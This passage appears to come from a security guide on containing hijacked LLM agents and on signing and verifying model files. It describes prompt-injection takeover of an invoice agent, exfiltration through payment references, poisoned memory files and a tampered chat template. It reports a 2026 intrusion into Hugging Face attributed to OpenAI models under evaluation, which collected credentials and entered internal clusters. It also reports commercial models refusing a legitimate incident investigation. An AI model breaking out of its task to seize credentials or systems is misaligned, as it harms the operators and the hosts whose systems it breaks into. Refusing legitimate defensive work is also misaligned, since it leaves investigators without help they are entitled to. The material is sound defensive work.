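*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) describes approaches that define the blast radius of a compromise as the set of all resources a program can reach in a graph of permissions. To find it for the invoice agent, the company lists everything the agent's credentials give access to, then everything those resources give access to, and continues until it finds nothing new. If the agent's server holds a key to the backup store and the backups include payroll, then payroll is inside the blast radius, even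 though nobody gave the agent access to it directly.

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) measures duration as time-to-contain, the interval from the start of an incident until an operator or an automatic switch contains it. This is longer than dwell time, which ends when a person notices the anomaly.

The total payments an attacker could prepare equal the agent's daily limit multiplied by the number of days until containment. At a limit of $100,000 a day, an attacker who controls the agent for 67 days, the average containment time in Clinton's survey on insider incidents, could prepare $6.7 million in payments. If the company contains the attack on the first day, it has to cancel at most $100,000.

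A quick response helps much less when data leaks. A supplier table of 10,000 records at one kilobyte each is 10 megabytes, which can be sent over an ordinary office connection in about a second. The company therefore has to limit in advance which data the agent can reach and where it can send that data.

### Containers, outbound connections and network segments

A container gives a program its own files and list of running processes. If the invoice agent and its three tools share one container, an injected command can read the payment tool's settings. If each runs in a separate container, the agent can only send the payment tool a structured call. Containers on one machine still share the operating system's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives stronger separation, but it uses more memory and usually takes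 longer to start.

The company should also deny outbound connections by default and permit only the few that the agent needs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the agent runs on an internal network and can reach the outside only through a gateway that checks each request. If the agent uses a built-in tool that bypasses the gateway, that tool cannot send anything outside the network. The agent's container also has no access to the host machine's files.

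Network segments apply the same rule between groups of machines. A segment for accounts might allow connections to the supplier database but none to payroll. On December 2, Gary Barlet of Illumio urged federal agencies to enforce such restrictions in the network rather than rely on an agent's instructions, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Illumio sells network segmentation, but his advice is consistent with the general rule of enforcing limits outside the model.

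### Keeping credentials away from the model

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that an agent holding a key can both use it and reveal it. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), once a key enters the model's context (the text the model is working from), copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages before the agent has made any request with the key. The company then has to replace the key because it can't be sure of finding every copy.

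Keys also spread through carelessness. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which presents a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in project settings and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), agent software still lacks standard practices for protecting credentials.

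A credential broker removes the keys from the agent altogether. In the version that *aiAuthZ* describes, a payment request would work like this:

1. The agent sends its request to the broker with a placeholder, such as "payments-key", where the key belongs.
2. The broker checks whether policy allows the request.
3. If it does, the broker inserts the real key and forwards the request to the payment service.

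An attacker who hijacks the agent finds no keys to steal, but can still send requests to the broker, which will carry out any that the policy allows. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* therefore concludes that a system needs independent authorisation as well as separated credentials. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds every key.

These designs have had little testing. Jin and colleagues present a prototype and a plan for evaluating it. *aiAuthZ* passes all 58 of its own tests, which mainly shows that the software does what its developers intended.

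### Revocation and logs

A broker also makes revocation simpler. The company can cut off the invoice agent by configuring the broker to refuse its requests, without changing a password at each service. Tokens already issued may keep working until they expire, so five-minute tokens add at most five minutes to the time-to-contain.

Investigators then need a record that the agent could not have altered. The gateway or broker should write it, on a machine the agent can't reach. Many systems also link the entries by hash. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and H is a hash function, the log stores

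*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

with each entry. Changing entry 40 changes *h*₄₀ and every later hash, so the alteration shows. This doesn't help if an attacker controls the log machine and recomputes the whole chain, or simply removes the latest entries. To detect that, the company has to copy the most recent hash to another system at regular intervals.

### Agyn, a platform that combines these controls

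*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform for running many agents inside an organisation. The platform uses Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers that groups related containers into pods.

1. When a user sends a message in a new conversation, the platform starts a pod for that user and task and gives it a new network identity.
2. The agent runs in the main container. Each tool server runs in a container of its own, with separate files and processes, and shares only a local network connection with the others.
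3. The platform places each secret only in the container that needs it, usually a tool's, and never in the agent's.
4. Access policies block every connection to an internal service that they don't explicitly permit.
5. After five minutes without activity, the platform stops the pod and deletes its network identity. The working files and the conversation remain, and the next message attaches them to a new pod.

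Deleting idle pods limits how long a hijacked process can run. However, if the agent has saved an injected instruction in a working file, the instruction remains after the pod is deleted and may hijack the next pod when the agent reads the file. After an incident, the company would have to stop the pod and also discard or inspect the files.

Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. This is plausible for credentials as long as no tool returns a secret in its output. The conclusion doesn't cover misuse of services the agent is allowed to use, and hard spending limits are unfinished. Their evaluation is a table of seven features, and their own product, Agyn, is the only one of the five platforms with all of them. They report no attacks on Agyn, so the design is a good illustration of the controls but not evidence of how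 well they work.

### The invoice agent before and after

Suppose the company first ran the agent and its tools together on one server, with the keys in a settings file. It then moved to separate containers, a broker and default-deny networking, and kept the limits on each tool described earlier. Someone who hijacks the agent could reach the following:

| | One server | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Copy the key and use it from anywhere | Prepare up to 20 payments a day of at most $5,000 each |
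| Supplier database | Copy the whole table with the stored password | Read one record per call |
| Old accounts program | Open, since it accepts every caller on the network | No connection |
| Outside addresses | Any | None directly |
| Other invoices | All files on the server | Files of the current task |
| Access ends when | The company has replaced every copied key | The company revokes one identity |

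The agent can now do less damage, but it could still fill the payment queue with fraudulent entries. It could also copy confidential details into the reference line of a payment to the attacker's account, and the data would leave the company when a clerk released the payment. Separating the containers doesn't prevent this, because the agent is using the payment tool as intended, but requiring the reference to match an invoice number would.

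### Model servers open to the internet

The table applies only if an attacker has to go through the agent. If the inference endpoint or a tool server accepts requests from the internet, a stranger can use it directly and the agent's limits don't apply.

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, has no built-in authentication. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the standard command for its official container image opens the service on every network interface, and many tutorials tell users to do the same. Anyone who can connect can use the machine's computing power and copy, create or delete models. A stranger could replace the invoice model with another of the same name.

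For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned all public IPv4 addresses on Ollama's default port daily from February 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026, with a few gaps. They counted an address only if it gave a valid Ollama response, then requested its model list and software version but never sent a prompt.

The daily count of exposed server addresses rose from 10,473 to 16,059, while the total over the year was 152,137. A published count is therefore hard to interpret unless the period it covers is stated. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 26.4% on only one day, but 10.3% appeared on at least 90 days.

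Few owners seem to install patches. For five known vulnerabilities, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running an affected version had upgraded by the end of the study. The share of servers with old software fell in most cases, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran later versions. For one flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, the share fell from 61% to 41% in two months. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend safer defaults and warnings from hosting companies over contacting owners one by one. The ten largest hosting providers accounted for 47% of their observations.

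Because the scan tracked addresses rather than servers, a server that upgraded and moved to a new address would count as one departure and one arrival, so the true patching rate may be somewhat higher. The scan also missed other ports and IPv6, the newer and far larger address system. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed one Ollama server among IPv6 network devices such as routers, where few people would run a model. It also notes that an open port alone doesn't prove that a model server is behind it.

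### Open tool servers

Counts of MCP servers, which offer tools to agents, vary even more. TrendAI's *MCP Security* found 492 with neither authentication nor encryption. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* identified 1,862 in 2025 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Three larger or more detailed studies followed in 2026: *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *MCP Servers on the Internet* by the internet-scanning company Censys, and *Exposed by Design* by Padilla.

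| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2025 | Shodan search, then a manual check of 119 servers | 1,862 exposed, and all 119 listed their tools without a login |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Two search engines, then an MCP handshake with each candidate | 28,715 candidates, 7,973 live, 3,233 with no authentication |
| Censys, April 2026 | Its own scan, reading each server's list of tools | 12,520 open services at 8,758 addresses |
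| Padilla, July 2026 | Eleven sources, then active security tests | 640 confirmed, 414 tested, 91.8% of those without OAuth |

A server without OAuth may still require an API key, so the 91.8% is not the share of servers that anyone can use. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 70% of servers had no OAuth, but only 41% had no authentication at all.

Growth figures need similar care. Censys counted 12,520 servers on April 28 and had over 21,000 in its data by May 6. It had only begun collecting on April 24, so part of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed. Many servers also disappear quickly; Padilla found that 41.6% of those confirmed in one run were gone three days later.

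A scan of advertised tools can't show whether the tools work or what kind of system is behind them. About 90 of the services Censys found offered tools with names such as "run_command", but Censys didn't call any of them. Some servers are probably honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. Censys suspects that one of these was a server that presented itself as a corporate production system and displayed what looked like API keys. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer system. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

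The scans show that thousands of servers respond to requests from anyone on the internet, but not how many of those servers matter. Nine of the services in the Censys data appeared to process payments. The invoice company would gain more from knowing whether its own servers are exposed, which it can check by scanning its addresses from outside. It can also keep the model and tool servers on a private network and put any remote access behind a proxy that requires a login. The company still needs authentication inside the network, which these scans don't reach, because an attacker may already be there.

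### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing workers. The intruder gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later identified the source as its own models, which were under evaluation at the time.

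Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security signals and look for connections between them. The company closed the route that let datasets run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

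The intruder read little customer content. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which lists five datasets and some operational records about search queries. But the blast radius depends on what the stolen credentials could open, and they opened several clusters. The loss was small partly because of what this intruder was looking for, and another intruder with the same access might have taken more.

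The worker processed files from strangers, so it should not have had access to credentials for other systems. The invoice company has a similar program, which extracts text from suppliers' PDF files. It needs only a file to read and a place to write the text, so it can run without keys or a network connection.

Speed was the other difficulty. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded actions between July 9 and July 13, most of which failed. Hugging Face observed that such agents can test more paths, replace failed ones faster and leave more evidence to interpret. Its own analysis agents went through the log in hours, rather than the days the company would have expected. The commercial models it tried first had refused much of this work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.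 The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to an outside provider. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

### When one agent in a chain is compromised

Compromise can also spread from one agent to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formal limit on how much a compromised agent in a chain of delegation can reach. In slightly simplified notation, the blast radius of agent *p* is

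BR(*p*) = *R*(*p*) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β_max(*p*) − β_used(*p*)}

*R*(*p*) is the set of resources that the agent's permissions cover, and blast(*r*) is a damage score between 0 and 1 for each resource. β_max is the agent's damage budget, and β_used is the part it has already used. If the budget is 0.5 and a payment scores 0.3, an agent that has prepared one payment has 0.2 left. It can still look up a supplier record that scores 0.01, but it can't prepare a second payment.

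If permissions and remaining budgets can only shrink at each delegation, a sub-agent's blast radius always lies within that of the agent that delegated to it. The limit is only as accurate as the scores, which somebody has to assign. It also covers only what an agent may do itself, not how it may influence others.

*Airlock* (2026) shows why influence needs separate treatment. Even if each agent gets its permissions from a single parent, agents on different branches may read the same shared files or memory. In the paper's example, a planner gives a household assistant a device schedule with a bad entry. By the time an alert arrives, the entry is in the assistant's memory and more lamp commands are on their way. Stopping the whole team protects the lamps but shuts down the assistant. Blocking all device commands also disables an independent agent that never read the schedule. A narrower response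 has to be applied in the right place before the next command takes effect.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose such a narrower response for chains of delegation. Their model separates the authority an agent received, *D*, from the authority it may use now, *E*:

*E* = *D* ∩ *M* ∩ *K*

*M* is the set of operations allowed in the current mode of that branch of the work, which can be normal, restricted or "jail". *K* is the set that policy allows, given the reported condition of the agent and those above it. A decision point outside the model computes *E* for each request. The system can therefore restrict the agent without changing or revoking its credentials.

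In the worked example, a user delegates to agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, which may read and write a record. Under the policy, A's condition matters for writing but not for reading.

| Event | Decision about C |
|---|---|
| All agents report normal | May read and write |
| A monitor reports that A is degraded | May read but not write |
| A's status is missing or out of date | May not write |
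| C takes in untrusted content and its branch goes to jail | May not write, and other branches carry on |
| An agent outside this chain is degraded | No change |

The fourth case also works upwards. B's handling of this task comes up for reassessment, while its unrelated tasks continue.

Khan and Syed derive five properties from these rules. One is that *E* never exceeds *D*, which is true by construction because an intersection can't be larger than any of its parts. Another is that restricting one branch doesn't affect an independent branch. They didn't build a working system or measure containment or delay. The model relies on an outside monitor to detect the compromise, and it can't reverse an action that has already happened. Jail mode restricts permissions but isolates a running program only if a sandbox enforces it.

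Agent-ZTA also follows lines of delegation, so it would miss part of the problem *Airlock* describes. If an agent on another branch had read the same poisoned file, Agent-ZTA would not restrict that agent until a monitor reported it too.

### The costs of containment

Tighter containment makes an agent less useful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends looking for the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its task. On a default-deny network, the invoice agent can't reach a supplier's new invoice portal until someone adds its address. But the same paper notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run without asking for approval because its sandbox limits the damage. A company that isolates an agent well can therefore send its staff fewer approval requests.

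Brokers and gateways add a short delay to each call, but waiting for missing information can take much longer. Agent-ZTA's default rule blocks every operation that depends on a monitor that has stopped reporting, so a fault in the monitor could halt payments as effectively as an attack could.

False alarms are a bigger problem when software responds to them automatically. If the agent performs 1,000 actions a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will stop the agent about once a day. If attacks come once a year, staff will see about 365 false alarms for every real attack and may start to ignore the alerts.

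Responding faster can also mean responding to the wrong thing. *OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as incident responders in simulated attacks. GPT-5.2 took its first containment step after investigating 27% of an episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70% and had the lowest false-positive rate, which was still 45%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the rates are out of date, but a responder of any kind has to choose between acting early and knowing more. (*OpenSec* uses "blast radius" for the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions, which is a different quantity from the one here.)

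Nitin Pillai of Appgate, a security company, argued at the event MeriTalk covered that human responders may be too slow to prevent theft by an agent. Appgate is developing an automatic kill switch that quarantines agents when they depart from their normal behaviour. For critical systems, an organisation could keep a person involved in the decision so that a false alarm doesn't cause a shutdown. An attacker who learns what triggers the switch could also set it off deliberately, for example by sending invoices that make the agent behave oddly on the day salaries and supplier payments are due.

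In general, software should make a response alone only if the company can easily undo it. Software can pause one copy of the invoice agent and hold its payments, because a clerk can release them an hour later. A person should decide whether to stop all 1,000 copies on the last day of the month.

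## Hashing and signing a model

Containment limits the damage an agent can do, but the company also needs to know that it is running the model it chose. An attacker could replace the model on an exposed server, or alter its files on the hub that hosts them or later in the company's own storage. Hashes and signatures can reveal such changes, but they prove less than people often assume.

### Integrity, authenticity and safety

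Integrity means the files have not changed since an earlier point. Authenticity means they come from the named signer. Safety means they do no harm when the company uses them.

A hash can establish a model's integrity. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a recorded hash shows the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, but not whether they were ever the right bytes. A fraudster who controls the developer's download page can replace both the model and the published hash, and the two will match. The fraudster can't sign the replacement without the developer's private key, so a signature establishes authenticity as well as integrity.

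Neither a matching hash nor a valid signature shows that a model is safe. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used software project for image recognition. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first malicious releases came from the project's own release process and had valid signed statements of origin. Anyone who checked those statements would have correctly concluded that the files came from Ultralytics. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those files had no such statements, which helped investigators tell the two batches apart.

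Google's case for signing models has a similar condition, that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A developer can also sign claims about a model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides these claims into three kinds.

| Signed claim | A valid signature establishes | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| These files make up model X | The files are the ones the developer signed | Whether they contain a backdoor |
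| We made X from these inputs by this process | The developer made this claim about X | Whether the account is true and complete |
| X scored 92% on a certain test | The developer made this claim about X | Whether the score is right, and how X behaves outside the test |

CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust the signer who made it less in future. This should discourage a developer with a reputation to protect, but not a fraudster who can open a new account.

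### OpenSSF Model Signing, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model-signing library in April 2025. Until then, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, describe it, users of hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face had no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developer intended. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format as a standard. If the developer of the invoice company's base model uses it with Sigstore, a free signing service, the process works like this:

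1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. It puts the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, because the same list in a different order would otherwise produce a different signature.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
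4. It stores the signed manifest in a bundle, together with the certificate that links the public key to the developer's identity.
5. It records the signing in a transparency log, a public record that can only be added to, and puts proof of the entry in the bundle.
6. The invoice company downloads the model and the bundle, and tells the verifying tool which identity it expects. The tool checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature. It then computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest.

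The bundle is a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model, and the same method works for any model format. One signature over the whole list is easier to manage than one for each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights of one release with the configuration of another, and every file would still pass verification.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could tamper with it before publication. A second signature at publication adds evidence that the developer meant to release the model. The company should verify the files after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory. At a gigabyte per second, hashing 14 gigabytes of weights takes 14 seconds, a short delay for a server that then runs for days.

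### One changed character

Suppose the model has four files. The weights file takes up nearly all of the 14 gigabytes. The tokenizer file defines how to divide text into tokens, and the configuration file describes the model's structure, such as its number of layers. The chat template is a short text file with rules for arranging the standing instructions and the user's messages into the sequence the model receives.

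The template puts message 0, which contains the company's standing instructions, at the start of that sequence. An attacker changes the 0 to a 1. The template now puts a different message there, and the model never receives the instructions, including the rule about changed bank details. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in manifest | Hash on disk | Full manifest | Manifest of weights only |
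|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match | Match |
| Tokenizer | 03b9 | 03b9 | Match | Not checked |
| Configuration | e5d2 | e5d2 | Match | Not checked |
| Chat template | 9a40 | 51f7 | No match | Not checked |
| Result | | | Verification fails | Verification passes |

If the manifest lists only the weights, verification passes because the signature is genuine and the weights are unchanged, even though the changed template makes the agent behave differently. Verification against the full manifest fails and identifies the changed file, but not who changed it or why. It would also fail if one of the company's own engineers had corrected a spelling mistake in the template, and the company would then have to review the new version and sign it itself.

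CoSAI describes one good reason for checking only some of the files. A hub may offer the same weights in several formats, and a user who downloads one format doesn't need to hash the others. A partial check is safe only if it covers every file that the company's software will load.

IBM, which signs models in its Granite family, tells users to check before verifying a model that nobody has added, removed or modified files. Its example command skips the folder and settings file that the version-control program Git creates. An attacker can change anything in a skipped location without causing verification to fail, so a company verifying a model should keep the list of exceptions short and ensure that its model server never loads files from those locations.

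### Short-lived certificates and long-lived keys

Traditionally, a developer signs models with a long-lived private key, which they keep secret, and distributes the matching public key to users. This works without any outside service, which suits isolated networks and organisations that already keep keys in special hardware. But a thief who copies the private key can sign anything until the developer discovers the theft and persuades every user to reject the key.

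Sigstore avoids storing a private key at all:

1. The developer, or the program that trains the model, logs in with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a token.
2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to that identity. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, an article from a software security company, the certificate lasts about ten minutes.
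4. The tool signs the manifest, records the signing in the log and discards the private key.

The invoice company may verify the model a year later, long after the certificate has expired. The verifying tool therefore uses the log entry or a signed timestamp to check that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for models.

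With Sigstore, users have to trust the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log instead of the developer's key storage. The public log also reveals who signed and when, which a company may not want for its internal models. The company can instead run a private Sigstore service or sign with ordinary keys, since the OpenSSF format supports both.

### How a transparency log works

Sigstore's log, Rekor, has to prove that an entry exists without sending the whole log to every user. Transparency logs usually do this with a tree of hashes. The log hashes each entry, then combines and hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single hash, called the root, covers every entry. In a log with eight entries, the proof for one entry consists of three other hashes. The verifying tool combines them with the entry's own hash and checks that the result matches the published root.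 A proof in a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

If the log's operator removes or alters an old entry, the root changes. Independent programs called monitors and witnesses keep copies of earlier roots, so they can detect the change. In a reply on a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) accepts that Sigstore depends on a central log but doesn't consider this a major problem, because monitors and witnesses watch the log.

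A developer could sign two models under the same name, log both, and give them to different users. The log would make both entries public, but somebody would still have to notice them, so Google's argument that the log rules out such attacks is a little too strong.

The protection also depends on the verifying software, in which researchers found several flaws in 2026. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes a version of Cosign, a Sigstore tool for containers and programs, that accepted proof of an unrelated log entry. Someone with a stolen signing identity could therefore sign a file without leaving a record that the identity's owner would find. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) describes a Sigstore library that accepted new signatures made with some long-lived keys after those keys had expired.

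The flaw that Chainguard reported in November let attackers get around the ten-minute limit. In Ed25519, a common signature method, one degenerate public key has a fixed signature that passes verification for every message. Sigstore accepted this key. An attacker with a single stolen login token could obtain a certificate for it and get the fixed signature timestamped before the certificate expired. That signature and timestamp would then work for any file indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on November 22, the day they received the report. A company that verifies models therefore has to keep its verifying software up to date.

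### An impostor with a similar name

Suppose the base model comes from a developer called Northfield Models. A fraudster registers "Northfie1d Models", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, uploads a backdoored copy and signs it. The signature is valid because the files do come from the account that signed them.

Users can guard against a fraudster posing as the developer by checking the signature against the developer's exact identity, obtained from somewhere other than the download page, such as a contract or the developer's main website. The OpenSSF tool requires both an identity and an identity provider to check a Sigstore signature. The provider matters because a careless or malicious one might let the fraudster log in under the real developer's email address. IBM's instructions, for example, specify an IBM email address and IBM's own login service.

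A hub that shows only the word "signed" gives little protection against this fraud, because the impostor's model gets the same label. The hub needs to show who signed each model and control who may sign in an organisation's name.

### A stolen signing account

If an attacker logs in to the developer's account, Sigstore issues a genuine certificate and every check passes. Nesbitt makes the same point about software registries that sign uploads themselves, where a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a legitimate one.

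The developer can make theft harder by requiring a hardware login key and by signing only from an automated release process instead of a personal account. The invoice company would then check for the identity of that process and reject a model signed by an individual employee. But attackers can compromise the release process too, as they did in the Ultralytics case. Requiring separate signatures from the training system and the release system would force them to compromise both.

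The log helps the developer discover the theft. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, an older PyPI guide to the signing tool, advises signers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity. If the log contains a Sunday entry in Northfield Models' name but the company released nothing that day, something is wrong. The developer can then publish the hashes of the thief's files so that users can block them. Waiting for the certificate to expire doesn't help, because signatures made during its ten minutes remain valid afterward.

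### An old version with a known flaw

Northfield Models releases version 1.2 in March, finds a backdoor in it in June and releases a clean version 1.3. An attacker who controls a download mirror offers version 1.2 labelled as version 1.3. The old files are unchanged and their signature is still genuine, so verification passes.

To prevent this, the company needs signed information about which version is current. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, provides it in a small signed file with a version number and an expiry date. The company's software rejects a file that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it accepted, so an attacker can't hide a new release for long by resending an old file. A simpler measure is a list of approved hashes that the company updates whenever a developer announces a flaw. Either way, the version number has to be inside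 something the developer signed, because an attacker can rename a file.

### A user who never verifies

Signing a model protects users from alterations by a distributor only if they verify the signature. CoSAI states that signing completely eliminates this risk, but a company that downloads and runs the files without verifying them is still exposed to it.

The most dependable defence is to verify models automatically and refuse to start any that fail. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a program that does this. When someone starts a pod with a particular label, the program adds a container that runs first and verifies the model. The main containers start only if the check succeeds.

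The developers class this version as alpha software, and it leaves some gaps for the company to close. A pod without the label starts unchecked, so the company needs a rule that rejects model servers that lack it. The check also runs only at startup, so other programs that can write to the same storage could alter the files after the check but before the server loads them. The storage should therefore be read-only.

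### Which model hubs use signatures

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025), the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 and was the first major model hub to do so. Customers can verify the weights, configuration and tokenizer together.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. The hub then verifies the signature and displays the result. Developers don't have to change how they work, which should make signing far more common. But the signature covers the model only from the moment of upload, so it can't reveal earlier tampering on the developer's own machines. Anyone who steals the developer's Kaggle password could also upload a model and get a valid signature.

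Signing still appears to be optional for publishers on Hugging Face, the largest of these hubs. A publisher can sign individual changes to a model's files or add an OpenSSF signature file. IBM adds one for Granite but calls the feature experimental. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported in April that Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models, and that many model repositories offered limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. The invoice company should therefore expect most models there to lack a signature it can use. It can still record the hash of the version it tested and reject any other, which protects integrity from then on but does not establish authenticity.

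### What gets developers to sign

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three hubs for ordinary software. It counted what developers published in 2023, including only packages with at least five versions.

| Registry | Approach to signing | Signed | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
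| Docker Hub (containers) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Discouraged, then withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Hugging Face had 296 valid signatures among 2.02 million changes, or about one in 6,800. Those signatures covered individual changes instead of complete models, so a model could contain both signed and unsigned work. These figures are now out of date. PyPI, for example, has since introduced signed statements based on Sigstore. Its standard publishing tool creates them by default for projects that log in through their build service.

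The comparison still suggests what influences signing. Requiring signatures was associated with far more of them, and a built-in tool was associated with better ones. Well-known attacks, including the one on the software company SolarWinds in 2020, had no measurable effect on signing. A hub that wants signed models will probably achieve more by requiring signatures and supplying a tool than by warning developers about attacks.

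Automatic signing can make signing look more widely adopted than it is. In *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026) studied 16.1 million code changes by 71,694 developers. About 24% of the changes were signed, but 82.69% of those were made through GitHub's website, which automatically signs changes with GitHub's own key. Such a signature shows that someone was logged in to the account, so an attacker with the password can get one too. Only 5.94% of developers who had made changes outside the website had ever signed one of those changes.

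Of 3,643 developers who had signed changes outside GitHub's website, 42% had published unsigned changes since their last signed one, and the share was higher among older accounts. About one in eight of their signatures failed GitHub's check, usually because the developer had never registered the key. The study covers public code, including many hobby projects, so companies that publish models may do better. But a missing signature is suspicious only if the developer normally signs, and very few developers on GitHub sign consistently.

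Verification is rarer than signing, even among specialists. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. All 18 said their teams signed their final products, but only three reported verifying signatures on software from outside, and for those three it was optional. One practitioner said of colleagues' signatures, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

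Ten of the 18 participants named key management as a difficulty, more than named any other problem, and some suggested Sigstore to address it. The researchers recruited many participants through professional contacts in software security, and one researcher contributes to a signing tool. Since the participants were mostly experts, verification is probably even less common elsewhere.

### How strong the keys need to be

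All of these checks assume that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. For RSA, the most common signature method in the four-registry study, this depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number, which is larger in longer keys.

In September 2026, AI coding agents twice helped break the public record for factoring RSA numbers. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits using its coding agent, Devin. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. Weis said many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now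 break 1024-bit keys.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of what longer keys would require. With the best published method for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows approximately as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this estimate, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to break as an 896-bit one, which is consistent with Weis's warning. A 2048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit key, so faster processors alone will not break it soon. A better method could. Chainguard's article of December 3 mentions rumours that AI companies had cracked RSA-2048, but the flaw the article describes is unrelated.

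Few developers still use the weakest keys. In the four-registry data for 2015 to 2023, 1024-bit keys accounted for 0.27% of RSA signatures on Maven Central and 0.14% on PyPI, though the Maven share still amounts to roughly 19,000 signatures in the sample. Close to half of the RSA signatures on each registry used 2048-bit keys, and most of the rest used longer ones.

The hash has to be strong too, because the signature covers the hash values in the manifest, not the files themselves. If an attacker can create a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, a signature on the first also works for the second. Researchers have been able to create such pairs for SHA-1, an old hash function, since 2017. Yet Shittu and colleagues found code changes signed with SHA-1 as recently as December 2025, and GitHub had marked most of the SHA-1 signatures as verified. Red Hat's *Model authenticity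 and transparency with Sigstore* lists SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the hash options in the model-signing library, and neither has this weakness.

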